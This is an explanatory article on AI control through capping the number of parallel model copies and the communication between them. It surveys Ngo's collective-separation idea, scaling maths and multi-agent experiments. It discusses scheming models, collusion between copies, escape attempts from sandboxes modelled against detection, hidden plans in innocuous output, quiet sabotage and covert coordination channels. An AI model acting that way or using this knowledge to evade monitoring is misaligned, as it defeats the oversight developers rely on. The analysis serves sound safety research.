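# Capping parallel AI copies and the communication between them

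## What does it mean to cap copies and the messages between them?

Capping parallel copies is a way to control a group of AI systems by limiting how many sessions of one model run at once and how those sessions can affect one another. A developer can start one session of a trained model or ten thousand, and can let the sessions exchange messages freely, in a narrow or supervised way, or not at all. Each running session is a copy (also called an instance), a limit on the number of copies is a copy cap, and any route by which one copy's output reaches another is a channel. Shared files and stored notes are also channels, because one copy can write something there that another later reads.

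A model may be safe and useful when it works alone, but a large group of its copies in close contact gets more done and could also do more harm. The group's collective capability, meaning what the copies can achieve together, may pass a danger level that no single copy comes near. A developer could then withhold the model or retrain it to be weaker. It could also keep using the model and limit the number of copies and their communication to hold the group below the danger level.

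Caps on copies and their communication matter most for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because developers hope to hand much of that work to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) outlines a programme in which multiple instances of one generation of model work with human researchers to align the next generation. They also estimate the probability that the new model is not scheming, meaning that it is not hiding goals of its own. The plan requires that the first generation is not scheming either, and limiting copies is one hedge in case it is. Developers already use large groups of agents. In September 2026, OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics with 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

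### One model, many copies

Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called its weights. Each time a computer loads that file and starts a session, it runs a copy of the model. Loading the file again costs far less than training the model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of copies.

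Every copy begins with the same skills and habits, since both are stored in the weights. Copies differ mainly in their context, the text each has in front of it, which includes its instructions, the files it has opened and its own work so far. Copies with similar contexts tend to behave similarly, even when the range of possible actions is very large. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents (copies that use tools and take many steps towards a task) came online together to build a computer game, and 18 of them created a branch of the code named "mvp-game-loop". It also describes a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, where several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where contexts differ, but still much less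 than among people.

Because the copies are alike, adding more of them helps less than adding independent ones would. If 20 copies share a blind spot, their agreement is little better evidence than one copy's opinion. The effective number of copies is the number of independent copies that would be as useful as the group, and it can be far below the number running.

To divide a research task among copies, someone has to make them differ. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. Each copy worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and started from a different research direction. The copies posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded code to a shared store, and a remote server scored their results. When the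 researchers left out the separate starting directions, the copies soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, and progress was slower.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a more structured set-up, in which four "librarian" agents write a survey of earlier methods and five researcher agents then work in parallel on one alignment failure. Each researcher writes up a proposed method as a short paper, waits for a monitor to approve its code, trains the target model within a fixed budget, and posts the score to a forum and a leaderboard. Every round starts a fresh session, so the agents have to rely on the shared record for anything learned in earlier rounds.

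Agents that share results can still duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which two agents with access to each other's notes built the same two features of a software library twice within 13 minutes, and the second versions did not improve the best score. The same kind of sharing can also spread a good idea quickly. In *Athanor* (2026), one of four agents researching model training found a fix for models that get stuck repeating themselves, and all four were using it within six hours.

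### The separate limits

"Limiting the swarm" can mean at least six different limits, though people often speak of it as one. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how a certain model recognises that it is being tested. The model has 40 layers, or stages of computation, and the laboratory assigns 20 copies of a research model to study two layers each. With no limits, all 20 copies post to one shared board, use one another's code and read what the previous day's copies wrote.

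Lowering the total to five copies means each must cover eight layers. The work then takes about four times as long, if it divides evenly, and the copies can test only five guesses at a time. But a cap on the total doesn't stop those five from pooling everything they learn.

The laboratory could cap group size separately from the total number of copies, for example by running all 20 in four groups of five with no channel between groups. This would probably reduce throughput, the useful research finished per unit of time, less than running only five copies in all. But a discovery about layer 12 would reach four other copies instead of 19, and another group might spend a day finding it again. Some of that repetition is useful, because two groups that trace the same mechanism without contact check each other's work. The check is weaker than it would be between two human teams, since the copies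 think alike.

Within a group the developer can also decide who may message whom, which is the network shape. Among *n* copies that can all reach one another there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of direct channels grows roughly with the square of the number of copies:

| Who can message whom | Pairs in direct contact, 20 copies | Pairs in direct contact, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
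| Each copy and one coordinator | 19 | 9,999 |
| Members of the same group of five | 40 | 20,000 |
| Everyone | 190 | 49,995,000 |

A coordinator gives the laboratory one place to read all the traffic, but a mistaken or hostile coordinator can message every other copy. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, warns that central controls can become single points of failure and reduce parallelism. Channels can also be one-way. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for networks of personal agents, lets the owner set an agent to receive only, send only, contact an approved list or contact nobody. In the example, the laboratory might make the copy that checks results receive-only, so it cannot coach the copies whose work it grades.

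A cap can also limit the length and format of messages. The laboratory might allow each copy 200 words a day, or replace free text with a form that has fields for the layer, the experiment and the size of the effect. The copies would lose the ability to share half-formed hunches and working code, which may be the most useful things they had to share. But a person could read every form, which nobody could do with a file of a million raw measurements. Fixed formats also make it harder for planted instructions to spread from copy to copy, though copies can still influence each other. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) includes an alignment-research setting in which one agent can sway another only by publishing findings. That agent can still choose which results to report and present its own direction as the more promising one.

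It is easy to overlook what the laboratory stores for later copies. If it wipes the board every night, the second day's copies will repeat the first day's dead ends. If it keeps the notes, the work accumulates, along with any errors or plans written into them. Storage can also undo a cap, because five copies a day for four days, each reading all the earlier notes, are much like a group of 20 spread out in time, even though no more than five ever run at once.

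The last limit is message auditing, in which people or other models read what the copies send, either before or after delivery. Reading messages before delivery can stop a bad one but makes every copy wait, while reading them afterwards avoids the wait but finds problems late. If each of the 20 copies sends 50 messages a day, a person who spends a minute on each of the 1,000 messages needs nearly 17 hours to read them all. At the same rate, 10,000 copies send 500,000 messages a day. So the developer has to let models do most of the reading, read only a sample of the messages, or tighten one of the other limits.

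Some commercial and open-source software already has settings for some of these limits. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compared the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one called Hermes, in which an agent can hand tasks to child agents that start with a fresh context and return only a summary. By default, three children run at once, and they cannot launch children of their own. The second default matters for any cap on copies, because counting only the copies that people start would miss those that other copies start.

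Isolation means that no channel exists at all, intended or not, and it is hard to secure. When Anthropic removed every direct line between agents in a pricing game, the agents still matched prices to the penny through the public listings board. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation runs, yet in 2026 a message board emerged among some of them in the run-up to a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

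### Where the idea came from

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo proposed the idea in two 2020 blog posts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people or better. *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) argues that a developer who trains a single AGI will have strong reasons to copy it many times and connect the copies so that they can share what they learn. The result is a "collective AGI". Ngo compared this with our own species, which became a problem for chimpanzees because millions of humans built up a culture together, not because one human was clever enough to take over the world.

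*AGIs as collectives* gives a mixed answer on whether such a collective would be safer than a single AGI able to do the same amount of work. The members have to pass information in some standard language, which people might be able to read, and limiting how much they can send might make their messages easier to read. But the collective can redesign its own structure to work better, and it may be harder to retrain. Its members may have different goals and work against each other, which would make the collective less single-minded, or competition among them may push it towards dangerous behaviour.

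In the comments, Donald Hobson doubted that narrow channels help people read the traffic. A tight limit forces the AIs to send what matters most, but it also rewards compression, and perfectly compressed data looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it. This is a good argument against limiting volume alone. Requiring messages to be plain sentences or a filled-in sheet partly addresses this problem. Hobson also thought the line between one AI and many was blurred, and suggested testing it by cutting every cable between two sets of computers and seeing whether each side still pursues a goal.

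Wei Dai asked what "safer" meant. Ngo replied that the main arguments for danger rest on properties such as agency and unbounded goals, so less of those properties should mean less risk. He conceded that risk might not fall at all until some threshold is crossed. This matters for copy caps because cutting a group from 10,000 copies to 5,000 does not reduce the risk if 500 are enough to do the damage. Dai thought most kinds of AGI were unsafe and saw little point in calling one safer for being less agentic, but he allowed that an AGI able to do safety research safely would be a success in itself.

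The sequel, *Safer sandboxing via collective separation*, appeared in September 2020. Ngo called it speculative brainstorming and offered it as an extra layer of security, not a primary solution. He argues that a single network is hard to weaken on demand, because removing parts of it means retraining, and restricting its memory or thinking time may make it worse at every task. A collective can easily be weakened by deploying only some of its members and limiting the communication between subsets of them.

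Ngo also guessed that discovering a new theory takes a great deal of intelligence and little contact with the world, while running a facility takes constant contact and less intelligence. So the whole collective might work out the physics of a new energy source in near-total isolation, while smaller subsets would design the power plants and still smaller ones would run them. Ngo recognized that the full collective could agree in advance on a plant with hidden flaws, which a small subset would build from memory and a smaller one would exploit. He preferred to address this by keeping detailed information about human society from the full collective and shutting subsets down after use, before they could report back.

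One commenter replied that AI design is an abstract subject too, so members of the collective could leave the isolated stage with plans for something far more capable and hide them in harmless-looking output. Another responded to Ngo's claim that people could contain a single member even if it were as intelligent as a hundred humans put together. This commenter estimated an 80% chance that the member would talk its handlers into giving it more power or freedom, and a 30% chance that it would escape and copy itself elsewhere. These numbers are guesses, but separation can only help while a single copy isn't dangerous on its own. Capping therefore makes sense for a limited period, which will end as models improve.

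AI-run alignment research also fits Ngo's scheme badly. He wanted the full collective to do abstract thinking in isolation and output brief text. The alignment research that laboratories now automate involves writing code, training models and using a lot of computing power, and its subject is how AI systems work and how people control them. A cap on research would have to restrict the stage at which Ngo would have used every copy.

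### Three ways a group can fail

Ngo's posts are mostly about how much a group can do. Hammond and colleagues provide the usual vocabulary for how groups go wrong, which sorts failures by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two copies each build the same feature. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, which can happen between copies of a single model if their instructions clash. Collusion is unwelcome cooperation. For a developer running a research group, that means cooperation its operators did not authorize and would not accept, such as a checking copy passing bad work because another copy wrote it.

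Limiting messages between copies gives them fewer chances to collude, but also fewer chances to find out that they are duplicating work or working against each other. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents become better at communicating and reasoning about one another, whereas greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse.

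## How much does adding copies achieve when they cannot talk?

The simplest case is a group of isolated copies that all attempt the same problem. Suppose each copy solves it with probability *p*, the attempts are independent, and someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. All *N* copies fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p*, the chance that a single copy succeeds, is 0.001, a group of 100 copies succeeds about 10% of the time, a group of 1,000 about 63% of the time, and a group of 10,000 almost always. Capping a group of 10,000 at 1,000 copies therefore reduces its chance of success by more than a third, and capping it at 100 reduces that chance by about 90%.

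Chances this small are normal for long problems. If a solution takes ten steps and a copy gets each one right half the time, *p* is 1/1,024, and about 709 attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

The formula works for a single problem but overestimates how many problems in a set will be solved. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The model solves 27% of them on an average attempt. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of the set. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

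*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems solved at least once often follows a power law in the number of attempts, so it rises much more slowly than the formula suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially, but problems with a tiny *p* slow the average improvement. As an extreme case, suppose copies have a 1% chance on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest. The average *p* is still 0.001, but even 10,000 copies will solve only a tenth of the problems.

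*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reports a similar result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. One run of GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems, and 32 separate runs together solved 46%. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. GPT-5 is an old model by now, but the experiment shows how little another hundred copies can add when a problem is too hard for the model.

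### Someone has to recognise the right answer

So far we have counted a group as successful if any copy finds the answer. But a laboratory with 10,000 proposals, one of them right, still has to work out which one it is. In mathematics a proof checker can do this, and in the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues a server scored every result. Much alignment research has no such check. If 1,000 copies each propose a test for whether a model is hiding its goals, the laboratory has no known answers to grade the tests against, because a model that hides its goals well looks the same as one that isn't hiding any.

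*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which two researchers said the bottleneck in coming up with research ideas was telling good ideas from bad ones. They thought AI systems would have little trouble producing ideas in bulk. Many of the other interviewees thought the systems lacked creativity.

Iyengar worked out what an imperfect checker does to the formula. Say the checker accepts a right answer with probability *T* and a wrong one with probability *F*, and the laboratory picks at random among the accepted answers. Then the chance of picking a right answer can never exceed

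*pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

however many copies it runs. In the example with *p* = 0.001, a checker that accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones sounds very good. But wrong answers are so much more common that they make up ten in every eleven answers it accepts:

| Copies | Success with a perfect checker | Success if the checker passes 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 6% |
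| 1,000 | 63% | 9% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 9% |

With this checker, a cap of 1,000 copies costs essentially nothing compared with 10,000. Better checking would be worth far more than more copies.

Voting is much worse than a checker at picking out correct answers. When Iyengar took the most common answer from many attempts at each of the mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off near 43%, although at least one attempt was right on 98% of the problems. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes eleven independent attempts at one problem. Only one was correct, so a majority vote could not have found it.

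Asking several models to judge the answers has the same weakness if the judges make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight judges. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that repeated agreement does not show that a learned judge is sound.

### How many copies is a group worth?

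The effective number of copies puts a figure on this similarity. To derive it, score each copy 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *v* be the variance of one copy's score and *r* the correlation between any two copies' scores, so that their covariance is *rv*. The variance of the average of *N* scores is

[*Nv* + *N*(*N* − 1)*rv*] / *N*² = (*v*/*N*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

The average of *M* independent copies would have variance *v*/*M*. If we set the two equal and solve for *M*, we get the effective number:

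*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/*r* but never passes it. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 copies are worth about 9 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth about 10. Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several people from one household, because they learn less from them than from the same number of strangers.

The effective number applies when a laboratory combines the copies' answers by voting or averaging. It can't simply replace *N* in the first formula, because a search needs only one success and its returns depend on how hard each problem is.

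Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models. Copies of a single model are presumably even more alike than the different models in this study.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how the effective number changes as a group grows. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found in rope-pulling experiments that people in larger groups each contributed less. In their model the correlation can fall as the group grows, as *r* = *cN*⁻ᵇ, which makes the fraction of copies that count

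*R*(*N*) = 1 / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*⁻ᵇ)

The exponent *b* matters most for a copy cap, because it decides what happens in very large groups:

| Value of *b* | Effective number in a large group | What more copies add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/*c* | Nothing, after the first few |
| Between 0 and 1 | *N*ᵇ/*c* | Less and less, but never nothing |
| 1 or more | Proportional to *N* | A steady amount |

Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted this curve to 44 combinations of model, task and working method, with groups of up to 30, and it fitted all of them closely. Some groups debated, some reconsidered their own answers, some read irrelevant text, and some answered separately and voted. Values of *c* and *b* estimated from groups of two, three and five predicted the results for groups of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5% to 12%, so a developer could learn a good deal from a small pilot before paying for a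 large group.

The groups that matter for isolation are those that answered separately. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, *b* was zero and *c* was 0.93 and 0.86, so any number of copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B was worth barely more than one. On arithmetic word problems, *c* was 0.43 and *b* was about 0.25, so 30 copies were worth about five. If the same curve held for 10,000 copies, they would be worth about 23, though Bertalanič and Fortuna do not claim it holds beyond 30.

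Even the result on word problems is less encouraging than it looks. It is based on a count of distinct answers, and there are many different ways to get a number wrong. When Bertalanič and Fortuna scored answers only as right or wrong, *b* was close to zero in every condition they fitted. Their figures also show strong agreement across a whole set of questions before any copy has read another's answer. Their statement that independent sampling has no correlation "by construction" is therefore true of repeated draws on one question but misleading for the whole set.

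They also modelled copies that do communicate. If each copy reads the answers of *k* others in each of *t* rounds, and each contact with the majority answer converts a dissenter with fixed probability *a*, then about (1 − *a*)ᵏᵗ of the original disagreement remains. For a given *a*, this fraction depends only on the product *kt*, so reading one other copy for four rounds has about the same effect as reading four copies for one round.

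In the tests, groups with the same product of contacts and rounds usually differed by no more than about 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale of agreement, though the gaps were larger when there was only one round. A developer who halves contacts to preserve variety will therefore gain little if the copies get twice as many rounds. On the word problems, 30 copies that reconsidered alone were worth about six by the count of distinct answers, while 30 that debated were worth 1.8, although both groups were about equally accurate.

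### Why mixed groups do better

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, approach the same problem through information theory. Let *X* be a question, *Y* its right answer and *Z* everything the agents write. Their bound is

*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *X*) ≤ *H*(*Y* | *X*)

The right-hand side is how uncertain the answer is once we know the question, and the left-hand side is how much of that uncertainty the agents' output removes. If a question has four equally likely answers, the uncertainty is two bits, so even a million agents cannot provide more than two bits of information about the answer.

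This is close to a truism, and it limits mixed groups as much as identical ones. The difference between them comes from a further assumption, that a group's output amounts to *K* separate channels of evidence, each uncovering a share *a* of what is still missing. At most (1 − *a*)ᴷ of the uncertainty then remains. If *a* is one half, three channels leave at most an eighth of the uncertainty, but sixteen copies that all reason the same way may be only one channel, which leaves at most half.

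Yang and colleagues tested this with three small open models on seven sets of questions. Two agents with different models and different personas (such as "expert mathematician") scored 67.7% by vote, while sixteen identical agents scored 65.3%. Groups of identical agents stopped improving at about four agents, and mixed groups at about eight.

Most of that gain isn't available to a developer who runs copies of one model. Varying only the personas cut the number of agents needed to match sixteen identical ones to eight, but it hardly raised the best score at any group size, which was 66.0% compared with 65.5% for identical agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing three model families raised the limit on the word problems from about 1.7 effective agents to 2.9, which is still a small number.

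The evidence in both papers comes mostly from small models answering questions that have one short correct answer. Research gives copies more room to differ, and tools can bring in evidence that the model doesn't already have. But Bertalanič and Fortuna found that a larger model from the same family was more uniform, with *c* rising from 0.85 to 0.96 on one set of questions when its copies debated. I would not apply the exact ceilings to research, but the basic problem probably exists there too.

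### Steps that have to wait for one another

Even perfectly varied copies can't speed up work that has to happen in order. Computer scientists describe this limit with Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job must run in sequence and the rest divides evenly among *N* copies, the job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days. Ten of those days are spent training a model, examining it and training it again, and these stages can't overlap because each needs the previous result. The other 90 days of work can be divided evenly among copies. Ten copies would finish the project in 19 days, 100 copies in 10.9 days and 1,000 copies in just under 10.1 days. It would take at least ten days with any number of copies. A cap of 100 copies would delay the project by less than a day compared with 1,000.

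We can rewrite Amdahl's formula as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*s*), which has the same form as the formula for the effective number, with *s* in place of *r*. But the remedies are different, because a more varied group still has to wait for the training run. Amdahl's formula also leaves out the work of splitting up a project and combining the results, which people or a coordinator have to do if the copies can't talk.

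*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI research as a whole. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, starts from the point that a second identical factory doubles output, while a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds little. More researchers help only if they can divide the work usefully and combine the results.

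Trammell names two obstacles for AIs doing research. Experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers need a million plans that don't repeat each other. Copies of today's models are bad at coming up with such different plans because their biases are highly correlated. Trammell writes that a hundred copies, each as clever as Einstein, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr.

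The limit can rise as tools for dividing and coordinating research improve, and Trammell's forecast depends on how fast they improve. If the tools keep pace with the growing number of researchers, progress can accelerate as standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but faster than technology in general, progress accelerates more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

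Economists disagree about how much such bottlenecks matter. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change that result if the automation of tasks advances quickly enough. This is consistent with Trammell, who also expects automation to speed up research greatly and says only that the limits on parallel work have barely been studied. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed period to make a small language model cheaper to train, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. A developer could use the same experiment to find how low a cap on copies can go before it slows research.

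A cap on copies also doesn't have to reduce total computation, since the remaining copies can work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared one long run with ten separate shorter runs that used the same total computation. Using ten runs raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath.

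The newer models gained less from being split into separate runs, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one. FrontierMath had only twelve tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain. Both ways of counting also gave credit if any submitted answer was right, which again assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. Still, automated research looks more like the software and mathematics tasks, where each step builds on earlier work, than like a list of separate questions. For such work, a developer may lose little by running one copy for ten hours instead of ten copies for one hour, although the results arrive nine hours later.

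### The same arithmetic for harm

Repeated attempts can also produce harmful results. Schaeffer and colleagues examined data on jailbreaking, in which attackers try many versions of a request until a model gives a harmful answer. For each request, the attackers' failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the failure rate on mathematics problems did.

A developer who is watching can interrupt the attempts, which changes the result. The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose copies try to break out of their sandboxes, and the developer stops every copy as soon as it detects one attempt. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and is otherwise either detected, with overall probability *d*, or fails unnoticed. If the attempts come one at a time, with time to respond after each, the only ones that settle the matter are the successes and the detections.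 So the chance that the copies ever succeed is

*p* / (*p* + *d*)

With *p* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.01 this is about 9%, whether there are 100 copies waiting their turn or 10,000. (With very few attempts it is lower, since they may run out first.) But if *N* copies all act before anyone responds, detection comes too late and the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ again. Between these extremes, the attempts come in batches of *N* with a chance to respond after each batch, and the formula is [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ] / [1 − (1 − *p* − *d*)ᴺ]:

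| Attempts before the developer can respond | Chance that one eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% |

A copy cap therefore works by limiting how many attempts the copies can make before the developer responds. If 100 copies each make an attempt every ten minutes and the developer needs an hour to respond, the copies make 600 attempts and the chance of success is about 45%. Responding within ten minutes cuts the chance to 14%, as does running about 17 copies with the one-hour response time.

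In this example, going much below 100 attempts per response achieves little, because even a single attempt at a time leaves a 9% risk. To reduce the risk further, the developer has to catch more attempts or make each one less likely to work. Raising *d* to 0.1 would lower the risk for single attempts to 1%. If *d* were zero, even one copy would eventually succeed.

Similarity between copies could lower or raise the risk. A thousand copies that all try the same hopeless trick are not much more dangerous than one. But if a monitor misses a trick the first time, it will probably miss it again, so later attempts are less likely to set off an alarm than the formula implies.

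A copy that breaks out of its sandbox can usually tell that it has succeeded, so escaping, unlike alignment research, usually doesn't depend on an imperfect checker. When research lacks a good checker, extra copies soon stop helping, but they may keep raising the chance of an escape. A copy cap is therefore most attractive for the research that is hardest to check, at least as protection against harms as obvious as an escape. The case for a cap is weaker as protection against quiet sabotage of the research, because a copy may be no better than the developer at telling whether its sabotage has succeeded.

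## What do controlled experiments show about letting copies talk?

Copies that exchange messages can divide a job as they go and check each other's work. But messages take time to write and read, and they can spread mistakes as easily as corrections. Experiments can measure whether the messages help overall if the comparison is fair. A group of eight does far more computation than one copy, so it may score higher even if the messages don't help. Researchers can control for this by giving one copy the whole group's computing budget, or by running the same number of copies without communication.

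### Jobs that divide and jobs that don't

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group, most with three working agents, for 260 combinations in all. Each attempt had about 4,800 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning, regardless of the number of agents, so each agent in a group had fewer than an agent working alone.

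| Set-up | Who exchanges messages | Turns per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Nobody | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other, in rounds of debate | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | Each agent with a coordinator | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | Each agent with a coordinator, and some agents directly | 44.3 | 45.2% |

These averages combine very different results across tasks. On financial analysis questions, a group with a coordinator solved 63.1% and a single agent solved 34.9%, a relative gain of 81%. In a crafting game based on Minecraft, all four kinds of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

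Kim and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In the crafting game, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the blocks and craft a stone wall. When a coordinator split the same job among three agents, one looked up the recipe, one checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and one did the work.

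Even on the financial questions, independent agents, which exchanged no messages, achieved most of the gain. They scored 57% higher than the single agent, a gain of about 20 percentage points, compared with 28 for the best group. On the other four kinds of task, the best group scored 9% higher than the single agent in web research, 6% higher in office work and 2% higher in terminal commands, but 2% lower in fixing software.

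Groups also seemed to help less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each score from features such as the model's general ability and the number of agents. In this formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, extra agents should make the result worse.

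The threshold is less certain than Kim and colleagues suggest. The term that produces it, −0.236, is not statistically significant after allowing for correlation between results on the same set of tasks (*p* = 0.105). They call the threshold their most robust finding because the term for the single agent's score remains significant after the same adjustment, but that term only shows that groups score higher where single agents score higher. Better evidence comes from the software and terminal tasks, where the 45% rule matched the outcome in 15 of 16 cases, although each case is based on only 20 tasks.

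Kim and colleagues also report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, and groups with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' written records, of how much extra work the errors caused, not of how many more tasks the groups failed. Independent groups failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. For groups with a coordinator, the ratio was about 1.

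A coordinator did catch some kinds of mistake. Groups with a coordinator overlooked something they had already established in 8% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. A developer might want to use a weaker model that it trusts more as the coordinator. In web research, strong agents with a weak coordinator scored 13 or 14 percentage points lower than an all-strong group when the models were OpenAI's or Google's, but only one point lower when they were Anthropic's. With all three companies' models, this arrangement worked better than weak agents with a strong coordinator.

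Kim and colleagues varied the size of the group only in a smaller test, with two Google models and at most nine agents. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents when they debated. These results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that groups hit a hard limit at three or four agents. That conclusion rests on a curve for the number of turns, 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724 for *n* agents, which predicts 157 turns for a group of ten. A fixed budget of 4,800 tokens would then leave about 31 per turn. But the limit comes from the fixed budget, so a developer who can pay for more tokens doesn't have to accept it.

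### A discussion that everyone reads

A larger budget doesn't always help, however. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) let computation grow with the group, but their groups still got worse beyond a certain size. In their system, SIMAS, one to eight copies of the same model take turns speaking for three rounds. Each copy has a different personality, set of beliefs and field of expertise, and reads everything said so far. The first copy then writes the final answer.

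The experiments used a small and a large version of each of two models, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, mostly on multiple-choice questions. The small versions got steadily worse as the number of copies grew. The large ones tended to improve at first and then decline, and performance fell most in logical subjects. On abstract algebra, eight copies of the large Llama model scored 27 percentage points below one copy.

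Larger groups also produce longer transcripts, which models can handle badly. To test whether length caused the decline, Li and colleagues padded every transcript to the same length with filler. The large Qwen model then scored 61% on abstract algebra with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. So length alone doesn't explain the decline, though the test doesn't identify which other effect of a larger group does. The individual scores are also very uncertain. Each subject had 17 questions, asked three times, so the gap between 73% and 65% is four answers out of 51.

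One of their transcripts, on a question about Aristotle, suggests what goes wrong. Groups of two or three copies stayed focused on the correct reasoning. With four or five, the discussion filled up with apologies and praise, and a mistaken reading gained ground. With eight, accuracy recovered, but only because the model already leaned towards the right answer and enough copies repeated it to outweigh the mistake.

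The amount of reading also grows quickly. With *n* copies and three rounds, there are 3*n* messages, and the writer of each one reads all the earlier ones, for a total of 3*n*(3*n* − 1)/2 readings. Going from two copies to eight raises the total from 15 to 276, or about 18 times as much reading.

Restricting which messages each agent reads can avoid this. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian and colleagues (2025) connected more than a thousand agents in a network where messages travel in one direction and each agent receives only local information. Li and colleagues summarize the result as a logistic curve, with performance rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Kim and colleagues are more doubtful, citing a survey that found no universal pattern. But if Qian and colleagues are right, restricting the network's shape could make a very large group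 more capable by keeping agents from overwhelming each other. A developer therefore can't assume that every limit on messages weakens the group.

### Copies trained to work together

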